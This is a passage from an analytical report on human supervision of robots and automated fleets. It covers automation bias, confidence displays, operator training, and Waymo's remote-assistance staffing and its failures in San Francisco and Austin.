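
Students who saw the software's confidence rating rejected more wrong recommendations when the rating was low, but they also rejected more correct ones. They did not get better at telling the two apart, and overall they performed no better than students who saw no rating.

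Even perfect use of the ratings might not have helped much. Suppose the students' own evidence about whether a recommendation was wrong had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5. If they knew only that the software was right 75% of the time, they could be correct at most about 82% of the time. Setting the best threshold for each of the 90% and 60% ratings would raise this by only about two percentage points. A more informative display could help more. In McGuirl and Sarter's study of pilots dealing with ice, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually the right choice. Pilots with the display were less prone to automation bias, although some reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

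Showing confidence ratings had no overall effect on time or workload. Decisions took longer and felt harder when the software was less confident, but confident recommendations offset this. The students had only one task, but an operator with too little time to check everything might gain more from knowing where to look. Earlier studies in which people had a second task found benefits from graded alarms.

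### Robots that assess their own competence

A confidence rating usually comes with a suggestion, and by then the robot may already be in trouble. Nicholas Conlon, Daniel Szafir and Nisar Ahmed have worked on robots that estimate, before starting a task, how well they are likely to do it. An operator could then send a different robot, choose an easier route or plan to watch more closely.

Such an assessment could give the operator information that a photograph can't, such as how often this kind of robot slips on a slope this steep. But it can cover only the failures its designers included. A forecast based on wheel grip and battery life would have missed the software fault that stopped a robot beyond the narrow gap in Brisbane. Reading assessments also takes attention, so an operator with ten robots would probably want to see only the worst ones.

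### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

If a label changes what the operator sees in a photograph, a simple remedy is to hide the label until the operator has made a judgement. In the thousand-image example, reviewing only the 116 flagged pictures at 15 seconds each takes 29 minutes. If the team also hides which pictures were flagged, the operator has to review all thousand, which takes over four hours.

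A team could show only the flagged pictures without their labels, so that the word "rope" wouldn't influence the operator, but the operator would still know that the detector had found something. Mixing in an equal number of unflagged pictures would hide that too, but it would double the time to 58 minutes, almost a whole Subterranean Challenge run. The detector missed only two targets in the whole set, so the extra pictures would probably include neither of them.

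Having operators judge a picture before they see the AI's label may suit important decisions better than routine ones. An operator could decide whether a picture shows a survivor before seeing the label, but use the label from the start when looking for backpacks. A fair trial would give operators who decide first the same total time as those who see the label immediately, because deciding first may lead them to catch more errors per picture but review fewer pictures. It should also record what operators do when their first judgement and the label disagree, since those who always switch to the label gain nothing from deciding first.

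### Practice with failures

Warnings do not solve the problem by themselves. Chen and Barnes told their participants what kind of error to expect. The students in the 2024 experiment knew that the software could be wrong, and they learned after every mission whether it had been. Graphs still did not help them reject more of the bad advice. But neither experiment compared people who were warned with people who were not, so the warnings may have prevented some errors.

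Evidence on training comes mostly from aviation and is mixed. Some training has made people less likely to follow wrong advice but no better at noticing what the machine missed, while other training has helped student pilots miss less. Recognising false alarms may be easier to teach than catching misses, because a false alarm gives trainees something on the screen to examine, while catching a miss requires them to learn where to look without a prompt. Ordinary experience does not seem to cure complacency, but people monitor a machine more closely when its reliability varies.

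Planned failures can save a lot of training time. One of Brisbane's six autonomous missions went badly wrong. If that rate were typical, a trainee would need an average of six 30-minute missions, or three hours, to see one such failure. An instructor could build one into every simulated mission. But trainees may become too suspicious, since people's trust falls after a machine's first failure and recovers slowly. Instructors should also count the good suggestions that trainees reject.

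### Estimating what the operator has noticed

If software could tell what an operator had overlooked, it could alert them only to that. The standard way to measure an operator's awareness is to stop the mission and ask questions. Chen and Barnes did this five times per mission, blanking the screen while people answered questions such as which robot was closest to a particular area. This works in a laboratory, but an operator in a real emergency can't stop to answer questions.

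Mouse movements are a cheap substitute for gaze tracking. Kaufmann and colleagues recorded the cursor's position 1.5 times a second to see which parts of their interface the supervisor used. They relied on earlier work showing that during an active task, a person's gaze is typically 77 pixels from the cursor, or about 2 cm on that study's screen. This is close enough to tell whether the supervisor was using the map or the list of robots, but often not which small picture they were looking at. The researchers ignored periods when the mouse had been still for more than ten seconds, since the supervisor might then have been reading or looking elsewhere.

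An eye tracker is more precise but still can't show why the operator looked at something. In *Attune*, Zhou (2026) records people's gaze as they watch several robots, then replays it so they can explain why their attention moved. Software finds further shifts and proposes patterns, which the operator confirms or corrects. Zhou found that gaze patterns varied between people. Designers could use such records to change how a robot moves when it needs attention, but the method takes time after each session and depends on people's memory of why they looked.

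Looking at something also doesn't guarantee understanding it. An operator may look straight at a motionless robot and think it is waiting for orders when it is stuck. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) cites work that combined eye tracking with measurements of brain activity to recognise air traffic controllers' awareness.

Software that estimates whether an operator has noticed a fault could issue many unnecessary alerts even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose an operator notices 80 of 100 robot faults, and the software judges correctly three times out of four whether the operator has noticed each one. It would alert the operator to 15 of the 20 overlooked faults but not to the other five. It would also issue alerts for 20 faults the operator already knew about, so more than half of its alerts would be unnecessary. For a serious fault, it would be safer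 to alert the operator every time.

### Why one session can mislead

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, while a real operator might use the same aid for months. Over that time, the operator could learn when to distrust it, start accepting all its suggestions, or stop responding to its alerts. The experts in Brisbane said they trusted the robots more after only a few missions. Methods from research outside robotics can separate these changes from an aid's initial effect.

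Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of software that assists human decisions, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the software repeatedly. Wang and Baiocchi define several effects that such trials should measure. Suppose robot operators with different histories all do the same search after eight weeks, with these invented results:

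| Operator's history | Targets found per hour |
|---|---|
| Never had the aid | 10 |
| Uses the aid for the first time today | 12 |
| Has used the aid throughout | 11 |
| Used the aid until today and now works without it | 8 |

The *immediate effect* is the benefit of using the aid for the first time, which is 12 − 10, or two more targets. The *habituation effect* is the change that comes from regular use, 11 − 12, or one fewer. Together they give the overall effect:

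overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = 2 − 1 = 1

A trial that tested only new users would have shown twice the aid's real benefit. The *skilling effect* is the difference in performance between people who lose the aid and people who never had it. Here, those who lost it averaged two fewer targets (8 against 10), which is the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. This loss matters for robot teams because an aid that depends on a radio link may fail when operators most need it.

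To measure all this, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the aid throughout, giving others no aid, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. Many trials instead show each person the aid on some decisions and hide it on others. That is efficient if each decision is independent, but a person who learns from the aid, or grows careless, will also decide differently without it. Wang and Baiocchi show with models of automation bias, alert fatigue and gradual learning that this design then gives biased results. The robot trials in which each person worked both with and without advice could have the same problem, although alternating the order reduces it.

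Wang and Baiocchi show how a short trial can mislead, but not whether robot operators get better or worse with practice. An aid could also slow people down at first and help once they know its weaknesses. Finding out would take a trial of weeks or months with enough operators in every group. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the software stays the same throughout. Updating a robot team's detector halfway through would change the errors its operators had just learned to recognise.

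## Supervised fleets in service: staffing and failures

Robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Their operators work in offices, sometimes in another state or overseas, and the companies call this work *remote assistance*. Two recent failures at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, show that problems seen in the experiments also occur in service. In San Francisco, more cars needed answers than the operators could handle. In Austin, an operator gave a wrong answer and the car acted on it.

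### How a car gets help

In most of the missions described so far, software made suggestions and the operator decided. Remote assistance partly reverses these roles. The car sends a question, the operator replies, and the software in the car decides whether to act on the reply.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a building site where traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car sends the operator a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. The operator can look through the car's outside cameras, rewind the video, and see a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. They can then mark a lane as closed, request a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

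A robotaxi sometimes proposes a plan when it asks a remote operator for help. Motional described an example in its reply to US Senator Edward Markey, who sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies in February 2026. When its robotaxi meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup or drop-off point, it stops and sends the operator a description of the scene and a plan. The operator approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage. Approving a plan is quicker than drawing one, but it risks automation bias.

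While a car waits for an operator to answer its request, its software keeps reassessing the scene. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an operator answers. The software can also reject an operator's reply or delay acting on it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waits to take the path an operator suggested because a cyclist is about to cross it.

If no reply comes, the vehicle has to reach a safe state by itself. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a driverless Aurora truck would, for example, pull off the freeway. Motional's cars stop, and the company may send someone to collect them.

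Most of the companies do not let operators drive the cars, but Tesla does as a last resort. Its operators can take over only when the car is almost stationary, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but told Markey that nobody had used it outside training.

Waymo's operators also do not watch the cars between requests. This saves a great deal of staff time and avoids the long waits that occurred in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment when operators did not notice that a drone needed help. But it works only if the car's software detects its own uncertainty. If the software misclassifies a scene with high confidence, the car sends no request and no operator checks its next action.

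Operators also cannot help in an emergency that lasts a second or two. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, an operator in Michigan called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo says that remote assistance is not meant for avoiding collisions and that an average reply takes "a matter of seconds"; that would be too slow in such an emergency.

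### How many cars for each operator

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest staffing figures. As of 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per operator. That is several times the 4 to 12 robots per operator at which performance peaked in simulations from the 2000s. But the operators in those simulations steered robots and searched for objects throughout the mission, while Waymo's operators answer short questions from whichever car needs help next.

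Waymo's other figures give an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy operators on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. The cars give about 400,000 rides a week, which leaves at most 106 seconds of operator time per ride. If an answer took 20 seconds, operators could give no more than about five answers per ride. The true number must be lower, because operators also check whether cars are clean or occupied, deal with collisions, and need some idle time so that cars don't have to queue.

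The average also doesn't reflect differences between operators. A request goes only to an operator with the right certificate, and only a specialist team in the United States handles collisions, police and other complex events. About half of Waymo's operators are in the Philippines and cannot take over the specialist team's work in a crisis.

The other companies disclosed less. The table combines their replies with follow-up figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and operator.

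| Company | Operators | One-way delay | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pennsylvania, number not given | Not given | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Michigan, "relatively small number" | 100–140 ms | 7 h 45 min, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | Nevada, number not given | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Nuro | United States, number not given | 200 ms | Not given |
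| Tesla | Texas and California, number not given | Not given | About 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | About 70 on duty in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | United States, number not given | 333 ms at worst | Not given |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk. They would be one in remote driving, since a car at 25 mph travels nearly 3 m in 250 ms. They matter much less in remote assistance, because the cars are often stationary when they send a request, and the operator takes far longer to understand the scene than the signal takes to arrive. The wait for a free operator can be even longer, but none of the companies published figures for it.

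Operators are also under some pressure to be quick. Waymo judges them on correctness and handling time, and Motional on successful completion and the time needed to connect and resolve a request. Measuring speed is reasonable when a car may be blocking a road, but hurried answers are more likely to be wrong. A Waymo operator who makes a mistake immediately loses their certificate and has to retrain before taking live requests again.

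### How many drones for each operator

Delivery drones raise the same staffing question, and US regulators are still writing the general rule. For now, delivery companies fly beyond the operator's sight under waivers or exemptions from older rules, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). The US aviation regulator, the FAA, counts seven drone operators with certificates under Part 135, the rules for small commercial air carriers, in its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026). Because the FAA grants these approvals case by case, the number of drones one person may oversee can differ from company to company.

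A proposed rule, Part 108, would replace many of the individual waivers. According to AirData, which sells drone software, the rule would create two jobs. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation. A flight coordinator would watch flights in real time and intervene when necessary, and could oversee several aircraft at once. The coordinator's role is closer to ordinary supervisory control than Waymo's system is, because the coordinator monitors flights without waiting for a question.

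The government has been slow to finish the rule. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* says that a draft went in July 2026 to the White House office that reviews regulations. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the draft was still under review on 3 December.

The safe number of drones per coordinator depends on how many could need help at once, although a fixed limit would be easy to enforce. One person might manage 20 drones on a calm day but be unable to manage five when a storm closes the drones' landing sites. A car can wait for help at the side of the road for an hour, but a hovering drone has to land before its battery runs out. A company asking to fly more drones per person should therefore have to show what the drones do if no coordinator responds.

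### San Francisco: too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car sometimes sends an operator a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests came faster than the operators could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

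Waymo eventually suspended its service. SFCTA, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, gives the consequences in its account of a city hearing in March 2026:

- More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes.
- People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two of them.
- At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

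The failure happened because Waymo's design overloaded its staff. The cars had a workable rule for dark traffic signals, but Waymo had added a human check without enough people to carry it out across a whole city. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

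A calculation with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 70 operators serve 1,000 cars and each answer takes 20 seconds. If each car sends one question an hour, only about six operators are busy at any moment. Then the traffic lights fail, and each car needs an answer after every two minutes of driving. The operators can give 3.5 answers a second, enough to keep only 420 cars moving. Another 70 cars are getting an answer and 510 are waiting, for about two and a half minutes each time. Keeping up would take at least 143 operators.

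The usual fan-out calculation would not have predicted this, because it assumes that robots need help at different times. Sharing a pool of operators is efficient for the same reason, since hundreds of cars usually run without trouble while one needs help. A power cut gives every car the same problem at once. Storms, large public events and software faults could do the same, so a fleet staffed for an ordinary day may not have enough operators when one of these happens.

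Waiting cars also created more work. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have needed to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car's question separately can easily lead an operator to answer the car at the back of a line first, even though it cannot move until the car at the front does.

Waymo told the hearing that the surge had delayed both its replies to cars and its answers on the hotline for emergency services. City officials said Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case. The worst harm therefore came partly from delays in a second queue, the hotline calls. An ambulance crew blocked by a robotaxi needs to reach a person at Waymo immediately, even if the car has sent no request.

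Afterwards, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also gave its hotline staff more training and began ranking problems by urgency. In the example above, 70 operators could handle the work if each car needed an answer only once every five minutes of driving, so asking less often is probably the most effective of these changes, but it also removes a safeguard. Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but it has not said how often an operator stopped a car from going at the wrong moment. If operators almost never did so, the checks did more harm than good, but if they did so regularly, the cars will now make some of those mistakes.

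Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study that added wait times to the fan-out formula, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, the ratio of operators to cars, or when it would have more capacity. The worldwide totals it had published two weeks earlier do not show how many operators were available to San Francisco on the day of the outage.

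### Austin: a wrong answer to a right question

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. Waymo's cars were breaking this rule before any operator's mistake became known. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes in the first months of the 2025–26 school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

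The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the case with the operator, which followed on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

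A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, an operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no collision.

It was daylight and the weather was clear. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give the operator's response time or describe what was on the screen. The NTSB has not determined a cause, so it is too early to say whether the operator was careless, had a poor view, or misunderstood the question. The passing cars may have made the bus look inactive, but this is a guess.

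Neither a missing US driving licence nor an out-of-date picture from a slow connection is likely to explain the operator's reply, though Markey's office asks about both. The operator was in Michigan, whereas Waymo's licensing exception and longer delays concern its staff in the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second would also hardly matter, because the stop arms were still out when the operator replied.

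The office's other question, why the car followed the advice, is more important. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. That safeguard works well if an operator suggests a path and the sensors detect a cyclist in it, because the car has its own evidence of the danger. In Austin the road ahead may have been clear, and the danger lay in what the bus signals meant. The car had requested help because it was unsure of that meaning, so it could not reliably use its own reading of the signals to check the operator's answer.

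The car could still have treated the reply as evidence, as the search software described earlier does with an operator's remarks. Suppose its software put the chance that the signals were active at 90%, and operators answer this kind of question wrongly 2% of the time. A "No" then lowers the odds from 9 to 1 to 9 to 49, which leaves a 16% chance that the signals are active. If passing an active bus is 20 times as bad as waiting behind an inactive one, the car should pass only when that chance is below about 5%, so it should wait and ask a second operator. If the second operator's errors are independent of the first's, another "No" would reduce the chance to about 0.4%.

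If a car was only 50% sure, a single "No" would lower that to 2%, and going would be reasonable. It would therefore be especially useful for the investigation to establish how sure the Waymo car was. If it was nearly certain and went anyway, Waymo's software gave too much weight to one person's answer.

The wording of the question may also have been a problem. It asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and the car is allowed to go if the operator answers "No" for either reason. A safer design might ask the operator to mark the stop arms on the picture, or to choose between "stop arms out", "stop arms in" and "can't tell". This takes longer, but a stopped car can usually wait a few more seconds.

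In most of the experiments, researchers planted errors in the machine's suggestions and counted how many the operator accepted. In Austin, however, the machine's first action was right and the operator's answer undid it. Experiments on remote assistance therefore also need to measure how often operators reverse the machine's correct decisions.

The trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the NTSB had made no such finding. The headline blames human error, as Elish's account predicts. That explanation is too simple, because Waymo vehicles had illegally passed school buses before and the company had already recalled its software over the same behaviour. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB is also investigating a further case, in Austin on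 25 March.

### Why nobody outside the companies can work out a failure rate

One wrong answer in Austin could reflect a bad system or a rare mistake in a good one. To tell which, an investigator would need to divide the number of wrong answers by the total number of answers. Waymo calls the frequency of requests a trade secret, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their operators intervene.

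The possible failure rate varies widely with the number of answers operators give per ride. At 400,000 rides a week, operators would give 40,000 answers a week if they averaged one for every ten rides, and 1.2 million if they averaged three per ride. If one answer a week were dangerous, the failure rate would be 1 in 40,000 at the lower volume and 1 in 1.2 million at the higher.

The number of wrong answers is also unknown. The Austin bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, and the school district reported what they recorded. Wrong answers at ordinary junctions are not recorded this way. If the car rejects the advice, or goes at the wrong moment but meets no traffic, the mistake may appear only in the company's own records.

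Even a complete list of wrong answers would not show whether operators make the cars safer. That also requires the successes, meaning the cases in which an operator stopped a car from making a mistake. Take two imaginary fleets whose cars each send 10,000 questions and would get 300 of them wrong without help:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Car's mistakes that operators correct | 270 | 30 |
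| Car's mistakes that remain | 30 | 270 |
| New mistakes that operators introduce | 50 | 50 |
| Total mistakes with operators | 80 | 320 |

Operators prevent nearly three-quarters of the mistakes in Fleet A and make Fleet B slightly worse. Yet each fleet has 50 cases like the one in Austin, so an investigator who saw only those cases could not tell the fleets apart.

Published safety records do not show how much remote operators contribute. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. If that is right, it is strong evidence for the service as a whole, but it does not separate the operators' contribution from the cars'. The figure would also leave out most of the harm in San Francisco, because a blocked ambulance is not a crash. Motional's statement that remote assistance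 has never contributed to a crash or near-miss at the company does not show the operators' contribution either, because it counts failures without giving the number of requests or successes.

The companies have some reason to be wary of publishing raw counts. May Mobility argued that the measures are not standardised and that comparing them could mislead. For example, following Waymo's response to the power cut, its cars will send fewer questions at dark signals, but that alone does not make them better at crossing. Motional's percentages are also hard to interpret. Unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. Motional credits better lane changing, which is plausible, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request grew.

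The measures need careful definition, but the companies already have the records. Waymo logs every exchange between an operator and a car, Aurora records its sessions, and May Mobility records its operators' screens. A regulator could draw a random sample of answered requests and have independent reviewers record what the car would have done alone, what the operator answered, and which was right. The reviewers would not see the outcome. If 3,000 answers contained no dangerous mistake, the true rate would very probably be below 1 in 1,000. Measuring rarer mistakes would take a larger sample, or one that concentrated on risky scenes, such as those involving school buses.

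The certification company TÜV SÜD visited one of Waymo's centres in 2025 as part of an audit. According to Waymo, the audit covered training, procedures and whether the work was assistance rather than remote driving, and it confirmed that Waymo's practices follow the industry's own guidance. Good procedures make mistakes less likely, but auditing them does not measure how many mistakes still occur.

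In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) asked the US road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance and announced a bill that would set standards for operators' location, qualifications and connection delays, and require reporting. Those standards would probably not have prevented either of Waymo's failures. The Austin operator was in the United States, and the cars in San Francisco waited because no operator was free, not because the connection was slow. Limits on waiting time in a citywide emergency would address the San Francisco failure more directly, and reporting both mistakes and successful corrections would show how common failures like the one in Austin are.
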